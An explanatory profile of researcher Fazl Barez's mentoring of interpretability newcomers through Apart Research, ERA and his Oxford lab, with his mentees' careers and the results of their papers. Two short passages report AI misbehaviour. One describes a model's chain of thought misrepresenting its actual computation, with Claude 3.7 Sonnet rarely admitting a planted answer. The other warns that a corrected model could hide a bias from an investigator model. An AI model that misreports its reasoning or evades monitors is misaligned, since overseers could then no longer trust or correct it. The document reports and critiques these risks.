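# Fazl Barez as a mentor of early-career interpretability researchers

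## Who is Fazl Barez, and through which programmes does he mentor new researchers?

Fazl Barez is an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, where he leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab (TSG Lab) with Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An older version of his homepage lists a first degree in economics, a master's in statistics and a doctorate in AI. The doctorate came from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, according to *Fazl Barez*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Around that time he did research internships at Huawei and Amazon and co-founded AI Safety Hub Edinburgh, according to the Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*. He then became a research fellow in Philip Torr's group at Oxford, the Torr Vision Group. He was also co-director and head of research at Apart Research, a non-profit that turns hackathon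 projects into papers. He has been a research consultant at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*, and by his own account worked with its Alignment team in 2024 and 2025.

Barez has published over 50 papers, according to *Dr. Fazl Barez*, his speaker biography for the Connected Life Summit, an Oxford conference. Many have a student or career-changer as first author.

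### The ideas behind the papers

Most of these papers are on interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. A language model learns from a huge number of examples to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

The smallest part that interpretability researchers usually study is the neuron, a unit whose activation is a number that changes with the input. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable task. For example, one project on Barez's publication list is a search for the circuits that continue a sequence of digits, number words or months.

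Single neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to address this by re-expressing the model's activations as many features, few of them active at once. In a common version, the SAE takes a list of activations x, computes a longer list of features f, and produces a reconstruction x̂ from f. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. If the method works, each feature stands for something a person can name.

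A plausible explanation of what a neuron or circuit does may still be wrong, so researchers test it by changing or switching off that part and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the explanation is right. In the Future of Life Institute's *Fazl Barez*, Barez calls a plausible explanation "only a first step" and asks for evidence that it identifies the real cause and holds beyond the examples first studied.

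Machine unlearning uses this kind of knowledge. It removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model, for instance by pruning (deleting) the neurons that seem to hold them. Relearning is the return of that knowledge when someone trains the model further.

In machine-learning papers, the first author by convention did most of the work, and the last author supervised it or heads the group. An asterisk marks people who contributed equally. On Barez's publication list, the asterisk often appears on both the first and last authors. A 2023 paper on the side effects of editing a model's facts has it on the first two authors and on Barez, who is last. His position suggests that he supervised the work, and the asterisk marks him as an equal contributor, but author order alone doesn't show how the two roles were divided or who had the idea. Here, a mentored paper is one of Barez's papers whose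 first author is on his list of past mentees or was a fellow or student in a programme where he mentored.

### Apart Research

Apart's route for newcomers starts with a sprint, a weekend hackathon that anyone can join online or at a local site. The interpretability sprint of November 2022 led to two papers. The organisers' write-up, *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, reports 147 sign-ups and 25 projects submitted by about 70 people. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, gave the opening talk. Participants rated the entries, and Nanda and Apart's director, Esben Kran, chose the winners.

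One winner was Alex Foote, a data scientist with a master's degree, who wanted a quicker way to see what a neuron responds to. The usual method is to collect and read texts that activate it strongly, but these are long and mostly irrelevant. Foote's program cut words from a text one at a time until it had the shortest piece that still activated the neuron about as strongly. It then used a second language model, BERT, to swap each remaining word for likely substitutes and measured the activation again. One neuron's activation was 2.90 on a piece of markup that appears to link to a figure in a scientific article, but 0.04 when the full stop and bracket at the start were removed. Nanda liked the project but found a flaw. The model reads from left to right, so cutting or swapping words after the point of highest activation is no use, because they cannot affect that activation. The project grew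 into Neuron to Graph, a method that Foote published in 2023 with co-authors including Nanda, Kran and Barez.

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two colleagues also won with an entry that tested a technique for rewriting single facts inside a model. After they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could make it insert "Rome" into an unrelated sentence, even one about Barack Obama's origins. The entry became the editing paper with asterisks beside the first and last names in its author list. Hoelscher-Obermaier later helped run Apart.

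Barez's part in the weekend is less clear. The organisers thank him and several others for making the event possible. They also thank him in *Results from the language model hackathon*, an account of a smaller event with 15 participants. His name on the later papers is better evidence of research mentoring than either acknowledgement.

After the sprint, promising teams could enter the Apart Lab fellowship, which Apart Research described in a funding proposal on the grants site Manifund around the start of 2024. The fellowship was remote and lasted three to six months. Fellows ran their own projects, while Apart supplied mentors, project management, deadlines and an internal peer review before a paper went to a conference or workshop. Apart also had a policy on withholding results that could do harm. Fellows were meant to be first author on their papers, so their first authorship partly reflects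 a programme rule. Apart wanted to add a stipend of $1,000 per fellow and buy 200 hours of outside senior mentoring at about $50 an hour.

The proposal lists 24 fellows for 2023. Ten had finished their research, and fellows had published six papers that year. Three of the six appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, or in workshops at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Workshop papers usually get lighter review than main-conference papers. Elsewhere in the proposal, Apart counts three papers accepted and five under review, so "published" presumably includes preprints. Far more people took part in the earlier stage, the sprints. Apart ran 17 of them that year, with more than 1,000 participants and over 170 projects.

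At least three people led Apart Research, so it is unclear how much of its output belongs to Barez. The Manifund proposal names Kran as director and Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director, and does not list Barez. A companion application from the same funding round lists Kran as director, Barez as "Co-director & Research Director" and Hoelscher-Obermaier as research lead. The titles may have changed between the two drafts. In a later Mentoring Club profile, *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*, Hoelscher-Obermaier describes himself as responsible for Apart Lab. For much of 2023 the organisation had the equivalent of two full-time staff. Barez probably had a large influence on its research in that period, but a paper from an Apart fellow counts as his mentoring only if something else, such as the author list, ties him to it.

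A reviewer of the Manifund proposal asked how anyone could know that a fellow who later gets a research job at Oxford would not have got one anyway. Apart Research replied that a first-author paper is close to a necessity for most research careers, and that newcomers are much less likely to produce one so quickly without structure and guidance. The first claim is plausible to anyone who has watched academic hiring, and Apart supported it by citing fellows who had spent most of their job interviews talking about their Apart project. Its only evidence for the second was the fellows' own belief that they could not have done as well alone, and it conceded that this evidence was "harder to come by". Apart did not offer the comparison group needed to support that claim.

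In late 2024 Apart added a step called the Studio between the sprint and the fellowship. Teams first spend about two weeks turning their hackathon entry into a blog post, then, if they wish, about four weeks on a research proposal, according to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*. Apart invites only some teams to the fellowship. In a November 2025 appeal for donations, Apart counted 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers since its start. Many of those fellows will have had mentors other than Barez, whose homepage by then listed Apart among his former posts.

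### ERA, and the question of MATS

The next programme is the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, which pairs junior researchers with mentors. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists sixteen people, from doctoral students to a retired US vice admiral, and Barez is one of them. His entry gives safety and interpretability as his subjects and mentions a tie to the Cambridge lab of David Krueger, who co-authored several of his papers. It doesn't name any fellows who worked with him, so it shows that he was a mentor but not what resulted from his mentoring.

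There is no sign that Barez ever ran a stream at MATS, a ten-week fellowship in Berkeley where established researchers guide the applicants accepted into their streams. None of his biographies mentions one, but this is weak evidence because they also leave out his ERA role. The known link is that one of his past mentees went on to MATS. Apart Lab is the most similar programme in which he had a documented role, with the important difference that its fellows usually arrived with a project they had begun at a sprint.

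### Oxford

At Oxford, Barez meets new researchers through courses and supervision. The University of Oxford's page *Fazl Barez* lists two courses, one on AI safety and alignment and one on interpretability, along with supervision of students in AI safety and machine learning. He was earlier a tutor in machine learning and reinforcement learning at Edinburgh, in 2019 and 2020.

The first of these, the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, ran for five days in October 2025. Any Oxford student could attend the morning lectures, but the afternoon labs were for students of one doctoral programme, Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS). In the interpretability lab, they practised activation patching, copying activations from one run of a model into another to find out which parts cause a given output. To pass, they also had to write 1,500 words on one way alignment can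 fail. Three teaching assistants helped, and the announced guest speakers included Nanda, Trager and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A course like this reaches far more people than a fellowship, but attending it is a much weaker connection than writing a paper together.

Barez works more closely with researchers in the TSG Lab. In 2026 the lab had two principal investigators, Barez and Trager, and ten other members: two research fellows, four graduate students, three research assistants and a visitor. Its list of people does not show who supervises each student, and Trager may be the main supervisor for some of them.

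The TSG Lab's *Vacancies* lists several ways to join the lab. Doctoral students apply through Engineering Science, Computer Science or AIMS, and can seek support from Oxford's Technical AI Governance programme, one of the few sources of full funding for such work at the university. The lab occasionally hires research assistants for short projects. Visiting researchers can stay for three to twelve months. Students already at Oxford can join through a dissertation, a fourth-year project, an internship or a reading group.

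The TSG Lab is harder for outsiders to join than Apart. Anyone with a free weekend could enter an Apart sprint and be judged on their project, whereas joining the lab mostly requires an Oxford place, a job opening or outside funding. The lab also gets a lot of email. It asks people to write only with specific questions and to put a code in the subject line. Anyone whose enquiry fits no category must first find the sentence about Claude Shannon's unicycles on Wikipedia and paste it into the email.

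The difference matters because Barez has said for years that he wants to mentor people from disadvantaged backgrounds. On his older homepage, he wrote that he mentored such students and invited them to get in touch. In the December 2025 version, he describes himself as "especially committed" to working with researchers from underrepresented, marginalised and otherwise disadvantaged backgrounds. He does not say how many he has taken on. Apart's model suited this aim fairly well because it was remote, free to join and had local sites in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. The Oxford lab can help visitors with a visa and a desk, but they normally have to bring their own funding. Overseas doctoral applicants have somewhat better prospects, because the lab directs those worried about fees to the governance programme's studentships.

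## Who are the researchers he has mentored, who writes with them, and where did they go?

In the December 2025 version of his homepage, Barez names eight past mentees and gives a current employer for each. They are Minseon Kim, Michelle Lo, Michael Lan, Lovis Heindrich, Philip Quirke, Clement Neo, Alex Foote and Luke Marks. He gives no dates and doesn't say what he counts as mentoring. The table adds the subject of the first paper each of them led with him and how they came to work with him.

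| Mentee | First paper led with Barez | Venue | Route in | Employer listed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Foote | What single neurons respond to | ICLR workshop, 2023 | Apart sprint | Ripjar |
| Philip Quirke | How a small model adds numbers | ICLR 2024 | Apart | Martian |
| Michelle Lo | How removed concepts come back | Findings of ACL 2024 | Apart Lab, probably after a sprint | DeepMind |
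| Michael Lan | How models continue a sequence | EMNLP 2024 | Unknown | Martian |
| Clement Neo | How parts of a model combine to predict a word | EMNLP 2024 | Probably Apart | Digital Trust Centre, Singapore |
| Luke Marks | What a model learns from human feedback | NeurIPS 2024 | Apart Lab | MATS |
| Lovis Heindrich | None on Barez's homepage | – | Unknown | Epoch AI |
| Minseon Kim | None on Barez's homepage | – | Unknown | Microsoft Research |

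EMNLP and ACL are leading conferences on language processing, and Findings is a companion volume to the main ACL programme. The lack of papers for Heindrich and Kim on Barez's homepage means little, because he shows only a selection of his work there. He also leaves out the papers in the table by Foote, Quirke, Lo and Lan.

Three of the eight, Alex Foote, Philip Quirke and Clement Neo, seem to have published their first research paper with Barez. Foote's and Quirke's pages in ML Anthology, an archive of machine-learning papers, each begin with the paper in the table. Neo's page in dblp, a larger computer-science database, begins with two papers from February 2024, both with Barez. Earlier work in another field might not appear in either database. It is unclear whether the joint paper was the first for the other five.

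Some first-time authors already have research experience. Neo, for example, had written up a study of a single neuron in the language model GPT-2 with Joseph Miller, in a post of about 2023. *Apart Research*, an Alignment Forum index by Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier, includes it among the posts connected with Apart. Barez is not one of the post's authors.

### Two changes of direction

Foote's hackathon entry of November 2022 became a workshop paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), within about five months. In its funding proposal, Apart Research called this "a publication at ICLR 2023" without mentioning the workshop. A longer version, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), followed in May. It covered every neuron in the model, instead of the 50 per layer sampled in the workshop paper, and compared the method with two simpler ones. It also had a new co-author,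 Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh.

Some of the advice Foote received clearly shows in the workshop paper. Its method deletes the sentences after the point of highest activation, which corrects the flaw that Nanda described in *Results from the interpretability hackathon*. Barez's part is less clear. The workshop paper lists him and Foote as equal contributors, but in the May version their asterisks stand for "Significant Contribution".

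Foote later wrote a paper alone, on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, for a workshop at the 2024 ICML conference. It is better evidence than the joint papers that Foote could carry out research independently. Barez lists Foote's job as one at Ripjar, a British data-analytics company, so by the end of 2025 the papers had not led to a post at an AI safety organisation.

Quirke made a bigger career change. He had been a software architect, developer, business analyst and Agile coach (someone who teaches software teams a way of planning their work), according to *Philip Quirke*, a profile by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation where he later worked. He had managed teams of up to 30 people. In its 2025 donation appeal, Apart Research describes him as an IT professional who arrived with "zero AI experience", then produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants. Quirke called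 his time at Apart a "transformation".

His paper on addition has only two authors, himself and Barez. It is the clearest case of direct mentoring on the list because no other senior author could have supervised it, though Apart's staff may have helped without being listed as authors. In February 2024 the two published another paper, with Neo as the third author.

Quirke then worked as a research project manager at FAR.AI and moved to Martian, a company that does interpretability research. Apart gives his title at Martian as research lead, while his FAR.AI profile gives it as research project manager, which may be left over from his old post. Apart presents the change as a result of its programme, but his years of running software teams probably helped him get both jobs.

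### The senior co-authors

A few senior researchers appear on several of these papers, and most of them are connected with places where Barez has worked. The table counts the papers each of them wrote with Barez and at least one of the eight mentees, treating a preprint and its conference version as one paper. The counts are minimums because they are not based on a complete list of Barez's papers.

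| Senior co-author | Connection with Barez | Papers | Mentees on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shay Cohen | School of Informatics, Edinburgh | 3 | Foote, Lo, Neo |
| Philip Torr | Head of Barez's research group at Oxford | 3 | Lan, Marks, Neo |
| David Krueger | Krueger's lab in Cambridge | 2 | Marks, Neo |
| Mor Geva | Early encouragement for Foote's project | 1 | Neo |

Barez already listed Oxford as one of his affiliations in April 2023, before any of his three papers with Cohen and a mentee appeared, so his co-authors did not simply change when he moved. Two of those papers came out as preprints in early 2024. Cohen is also his most frequent co-author in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, with four shared entries.

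Krueger joined Marks's paper on human feedback after work on it had begun. Barez's older homepage lists a 2023 version whose named authors include Torr but not Krueger. The 2024 NeurIPS version adds Krueger and Neo as authors and no longer lists Luna Mendez. By then, Barez was affiliated with Krueger's lab, according to the ERA Fellowship.

Geva became a co-author later than the others, but Foote and colleagues had already thanked Geva "for encouraging the idea" in May 2023. Geva then co-wrote Neo's paper on how models process images, which came out as a preprint in October 2024 and appeared at ICLR in 2025. Since then Geva and Barez have written at least two more papers together on removing knowledge from models, without any of the eight mentees.

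Amir Abdullah has written with Barez and his mentees more often than any of these four. He is on at least four such papers, with Marks, Quirke, Neo and Lan among the co-authors. On Marks's NeurIPS paper, Abdullah, Marks and Barez all have asterisks for equal contribution. On two later papers Abdullah is the last author, the usual place for a supervisor, and Barez comes just before him. Abdullah, as well as the professors, may therefore have helped train these researchers.

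Co-authorship doesn't show how closely someone mentored a researcher. The last three names on Marks's paper are Krueger, Torr and Barez, in that order. Any of them might have met Marks every week, or have read one draft and suggested an experiment. Barez is listed last with an asterisk, as he is on the papers led by Foote, Lo and Neo. That fits a mentor who works closely with a beginner, but Barez could also have supplied the idea while the mentee ran the experiments.

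Author lists can also suggest mentoring where there may have been none. Quirke and Tingchen Fu each wrote a paper with Barez as the only co-author, Fu's in 2025 and Quirke's earlier, but only Quirke is on Barez's list of past mentees. Fu may be a current mentee or simply a colleague.

### How the mentees are connected with one another

The acknowledgements also record help from people who weren't authors. Foote and colleagues thank Lo for help with the literature review. About eight months later, Lo was first author of *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), a paper on whether models recover deleted knowledge. The three authors thank Neo for comments on a draft, Kran for organising the interpretability hackathon, and Apart Lab for its support. Neo's own first papers came out at around the time of those comments. This looks more like a small research group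 than a set of separate pairings with Barez.

Some of the mentees now write together without him. Quirke, Neo and Marks all co-wrote *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), a set of practice problems for interpretability methods in which small models turn plain-English questions into database queries. Abdullah is the last author. Barez and Quirke did, however, both co-write a 2026 paper led by Lan, which calls for a system to audit interpretability findings after publication.

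Lan and Neo had also joined a much larger team for *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez, Wu and colleagues. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it gives an answer. The paper argues that this text can be a poor guide to what the model computed. In one cited experiment, researchers put an answer into the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time. Barez and his colleagues estimate that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought nevertheless treated it as a way to interpret a model.

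Barez is first author, so this is not a mentored paper. Its sixteen authors include Tung-Yu Wu, who by 2026 was a research assistant in Barez's Oxford lab; Trager, the lab's other leader; and Yoshua Bengio. A revised version, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), names seven of them as core contributors, but not Lan or Neo. The acknowledgements list Heindrich, Quirke and Lo, so five of the eight mentees had some part in the paper. Most of them had finished their first project with Barez at least a year earlier, which suggests that he stays in touch with the people he mentors.

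### Where they work

Two of the eight, Lan and Quirke, went to Martian, a company that studies how models work and sells products based on that research. In December 2025 Barez described himself as an adviser to Martian and said he wanted to commercialise interpretability research through start-ups. By November 2026 he was listing Martian as his second affiliation, after Oxford.

These two jobs are therefore weak evidence of what outside employers think of his mentees. He may have recommended both of them, which would have been very practical help, but the jobs would then reflect his contacts as well as their training. One of them may also have been there first and brought him in. Lan was still calling himself independent in July 2025, and the start date of Barez's advisory role is not public.

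Neo's employer, the Digital Trust Centre, also has a link with Barez. The centre is part of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and Barez holds a research affiliation there, according to the Oxford Martin School. Marks's case is less certain. Barez gives Marks's affiliation as MATS, but a month earlier Apart Research had reported that Marks was a research fellow at Anthropic, where Barez had worked with the Alignment team. Anthropic is a large company, and nothing suggests that Barez had a say in the appointment. Marks credits the Apart fellowship as a whole with "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress", meaning progress that would not have happened without it.

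Kim, Lo, Heindrich and Foote work at organisations with no known tie to Barez. Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research are hard to get into, so Lo's and Kim's jobs are some evidence of their ability. They are weaker evidence of Barez's influence as a mentor, particularly for Kim, because it isn't clear what the mentoring involved or how much research Kim had done before it.

In June 2026, none of the eight was a member of the TSG Lab, which Barez built at Oxford with other people. The researchers he had mentored earlier went elsewhere.

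Neo has since begun to teach others. In September 2025 he spoke to students at NTU about interpretability and encouraged them to learn by building things and running experiments, according to NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025). That month he was also the last of four authors on a paper about how training on human preferences changes a model. The following year he led the work on *Spectra*, a software library for studying models that handle both images and text (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It continues the subject of his ICLR paper with Barez, and Luke Ong, one of the senior authors on that paper, is the last author this time.

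## What did the mentored interpretability papers find, and who has used them?

Neuron to Graph (N2G) has the clearest record of use by other researchers among the interpretability papers that Barez's mentees led. OpenAI adapted it in 2024, and a group in Hong Kong used it in 2026. Both applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although Alex Foote had designed it for neurons.

### How Neuron to Graph works

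N2G describes a neuron in a form that a person can read and a computer can check. The description lists the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make the neuron fire and the tokens that must come before them.

One example in the paper is a neuron that fires on "except" when certain words, such as "everyone", come before it. Foote and colleagues start with the 1,024-token texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose one contains "everyone except". The program finds the token with the highest activation, "except", and removes the rest of the text. It then puts back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original level. If "except" alone doesn't reach that level but "everyone except" does, the program keeps just those two words.

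Next, the program masks each remaining word in turn and measures the activation again. A word's importance is

importance = 1 − (activation with the word masked ÷ activation with the word present).

If masking "everyone" cuts the activation from 4 to 0.4, for instance, its importance is 0.9. A word that makes no difference scores 0.

The roughly ten texts used to build a graph can't contain every phrase that would activate the neuron. So, as in the hackathon version, the program replaces each important word with likely substitutes, perhaps "everyone" with "everybody", and keeps the substitutes that preserve more than half of the activation.

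Finally, it merges the surviving phrases into a graph. "Except" is the firing token, the words that can precede it branch off from it, and unimportant words become wildcards. To predict the neuron's activation on a new text, the program looks for "except" and reads backwards to see whether the earlier words match one of the branches. (One passage in the paper has this neuron firing on "everyone" instead, but the caption to the graph gives the order used here.)

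The graphs are also easy to search. Foote and colleagues looked for neurons with the same token as both trigger and context, and found one that fires on many unrelated tokens if they belong to a repeated sequence. They also compared every pair of neurons in the model and found 60 pairs with nearly the same graph. The model may spread one concept over several neurons, or training may have favoured backup neurons. Either way, anyone removing a harmful behaviour by switching off neurons would need to find all the copies.

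### How well the graphs predict

Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer, or 18,432 in all. Building every graph took about 48 hours, or roughly nine seconds per neuron, on one Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor.

They used ten texts to build each graph and ten others to test it. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. They compared N2G with two simpler methods. A token lookup predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it before, regardless of context. A phrase lookup also requires the same five preceding tokens.

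| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | Phrase lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer, but its score falls by almost half between the first layer and the last. Precision falls much more than recall, so the main problem in later layers is false alarms.

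Neurons in early layers tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones often respond to more abstract ideas that can be expressed in many ways. In their workshop paper, Foote and colleagues show a neuron in the fourth layer whose firing depends on whether the text is about software licensing. N2G can match only exact tokens, and no short list of phrases covers that subject. Ten texts are also too few to show every context in which such a neuron fires.

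The test was fairly easy for the method. The model uses an activation function meant to give each neuron a single meaning, so an ordinary model would probably be harder. The test texts also came from the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly, which leaves out weaker activations. The workshop paper had reported slightly better scores on its smaller sample of neurons, from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last.

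### OpenAI and the Hong Kong group

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) needed a way to tell whether an SAE's features had simple explanations. An earlier OpenAI method had GPT-4 write an explanation in English and then predict activations from it. This method could give high scores to explanations that were too broad. For example, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. Catching such errors requires checking many texts on which the feature should not fire, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4.

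The OpenAI team instead used an improved version of N2G, which they called "substantially less expressive but much cheaper". They built each graph from up to 16 texts chosen at random from all those that activated the feature, not just the strongest. They also checked whether a feature depended on a token's position in the text. The method helped them compare the common SAE design, which penalizes active features, with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. The graphs for TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for the common design, with only slightly lower precision.

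This is good evidence that N2G was useful to people who had no reason to do its authors a favour, though its role was small. OpenAI described its work with N2G as "an initial exploration", and N2G was one of several measures in a paper mainly about making SAEs larger. The paper's best-known result was an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, while the main N2G results were for the much smaller GPT-2.

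Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made greater use of N2G in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*. They trained an SAE whose features describe whole steps of a model's written reasoning instead of single tokens, and used N2G to find the wording associated with each feature. The graphs reached an F1 of 0.79 on school maths problems and 0.76 on code when more features could be active, but only 0.53 and 0.37 under the strictest limit. Yang and colleagues concluded that the strict limit had forced several ideas into one feature.

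That may be right, but a feature with a single abstract meaning could also get a low N2G score, as neurons in later layers did in Foote's test. The explanation also doesn't fully fit the results on a set of harder maths problems, where the middle setting did worse than the strictest one.

Yang and colleagues then had the language model Gemini 3 Pro turn the patterns into short labels and grouped them by subject. Documentation and syntax together made up over 45% of the features learned from code. Yang and colleagues also cite Michael Lan's work with Barez on whether different models learn similar SAE features, but only as background.

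### The return to single neurons

SAEs became popular partly because single neurons seemed too muddled to study. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this impression was largely mistaken. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons. In 2023, the project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

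The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain "iy", but the path from one to the next makes sense. But Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers still understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

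Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a related conclusion at Anthropic by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

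N2G describes what makes a neuron fire but not what the neuron then does, a limit that Foote's test could not reveal. One graph in the paper has three separate parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Foote and colleagues interpret this as a neuron with three unrelated behaviours. They may be right, but the graph doesn't show whether the neuron has the same effect in all three cases.

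There is no sign that N2G contributed to this renewed interest. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), names eight earlier works that kept studying neurons after most of the field had moved on, and N2G is not among them. Its aim is similar to N2G's, though. Tigges and colleagues have AI agents run experiments on a neuron and describe it in plain English, then test whether another model can use the description to predict when the neuron fires. That model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Foote and colleagues had preferred graphs to English because graphs were easier to search and compare. That advantage matters less now that a language model can easily search thousands of descriptions.

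### Addition, images and unanswerable questions

Philip Quirke's paper with Barez, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2024), tries to fully explain a much simpler model. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers such as two five-digit integers. The model worked on each digit position separately, adding the two digits, checking whether the column to the right produced a carry, and combining the results. This helped Quirke and Barez explain why the model did badly on a rare kind of sum. In 44445 + 55555, a carry from the last column has to pass through four columns that each add up to nine. The model writes its answer from the left, so its first digit depends on that carry. Four nines in a row turn up in only about one in 10,000 random sums, so a good average score would hide the problem. In a later paper with Clement Neo, they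 put a trained addition model inside a larger one and trained the larger model to subtract as well. It reused much of the addition circuit.

Neo then led *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LLaVA turns an image into visual tokens, which its language model processes along with the words of the question. When Neo and colleagues removed the tokens from the part of the image that contained an object, the model's accuracy at identifying the object fell by over 70%. Information about an object therefore seems to stay largely in the tokens from that part of the image. The team also translated the visual tokens' internal states into the nearest words at each layer, and in later layers these words increasingly described what was in the image. The model then gathered the information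 at the last position in the prompt, much as text-only models do when they recall a fact.

Lovis Heindrich's paper with Barez and two others, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), has a less encouraging result. It tests whether an SAE feature that seems to represent an idea in one set of examples still does so in another. The idea is answerability, or whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. They tested features from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 on several sets of questions and compared them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Probes did better than SAE features on the kind of question used to train the probes. On other kinds, the SAE features were inconsistent and the probes also varied widely. A feature labelled "unanswerable question" might therefore be detecting something narrower, such as the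 style of one dataset. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a feature to flag unanswerable questions.

In all four projects, the researchers used an explanation to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Foote tried the graphs on new texts, Quirke and Barez looked for sums that the model's method should get wrong, Neo removed the tokens that should matter, and Heindrich changed the dataset. This is close to the standard Barez sets when he calls a plausible explanation only a first step.

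The most complete explanation, however, is of the smallest model. A one-layer network that only adds has no other task to interfere with its circuit, and a large language model may add differently. People can use LLaVA and Gemma 2, but the papers on them each explain one ability and leave most of the model unexplained. N2G falls between these, covering every neuron in its model, but its graphs become less accurate within six layers.

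### A plan for people who aren't AI researchers

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let doctors, lawyers and other experts inspect and correct a model without knowing how it works inside. The paper cites N2G as an early attempt to automate interpretability. The proposed system would go much further by explaining a particular answer and then changing the model.

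In the main example, a GP asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery and what it took into account. A second model, the investigator, reads the first model's activations and answers in plain English. It reports that the patient's heart condition and age mattered most, but hair colour also had an influence. The GP says hair colour should not matter. An agent, a language model that can use other tools, then chooses a way to remove the influence of hair colour, permanently changes the medical model and checks for side effects.

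To train the investigator, researchers would give the medical model known instructions, such as "answer as Harry Potter", and record its activations. The investigator would learn to work out the instruction from the activations alone. This training gives some idea of what the investigator can detect reliably, though it may miss anything unlike its training examples.

Barez divides the work into eight research questions, from forming a hypothesis about the model to checking that a correction holds up. The question closest to the earlier papers is how to find out what a component actually detects. A neuron that fires on "patient age 72" might respond to age, to medical risk or to any number above 50. Barez would test it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If it detects risk, switching it off to correct an age bias would also damage the model's legitimate medical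 judgement.

Barez proposes a good measure of success, one that an explanation would fail if it sounded convincing but hid a mistake. He would give experts answers with known errors and count how many of the errors they catch with the system's explanation, compared with no explanation or with the model's own account of its reasoning. He would also count how often an explanation leads them to reject a correct answer.

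The correction step is harder to defend. In the hair-colour example, the system uses the same investigator to guide the change and to check whether it worked. The model could learn to keep using hair colour in a way the investigator can't detect. Comparing the model's advice on patients who differ only in hair colour would be a better check. Heindrich's results also suggest that a correction based on one group of cases may not work on others, and Michelle Lo, working with Barez, found that removed concepts can come back with further training.

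Permanent changes also give a lot of power to whoever requests them. Barez imagines a patient with a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, and breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor who made this correction would teach the model to overlook the same emergency in later patients. Barez recognises that permanent changes can compound and plans to monitor side effects, but the system would also need a way to check the expert's corrections.

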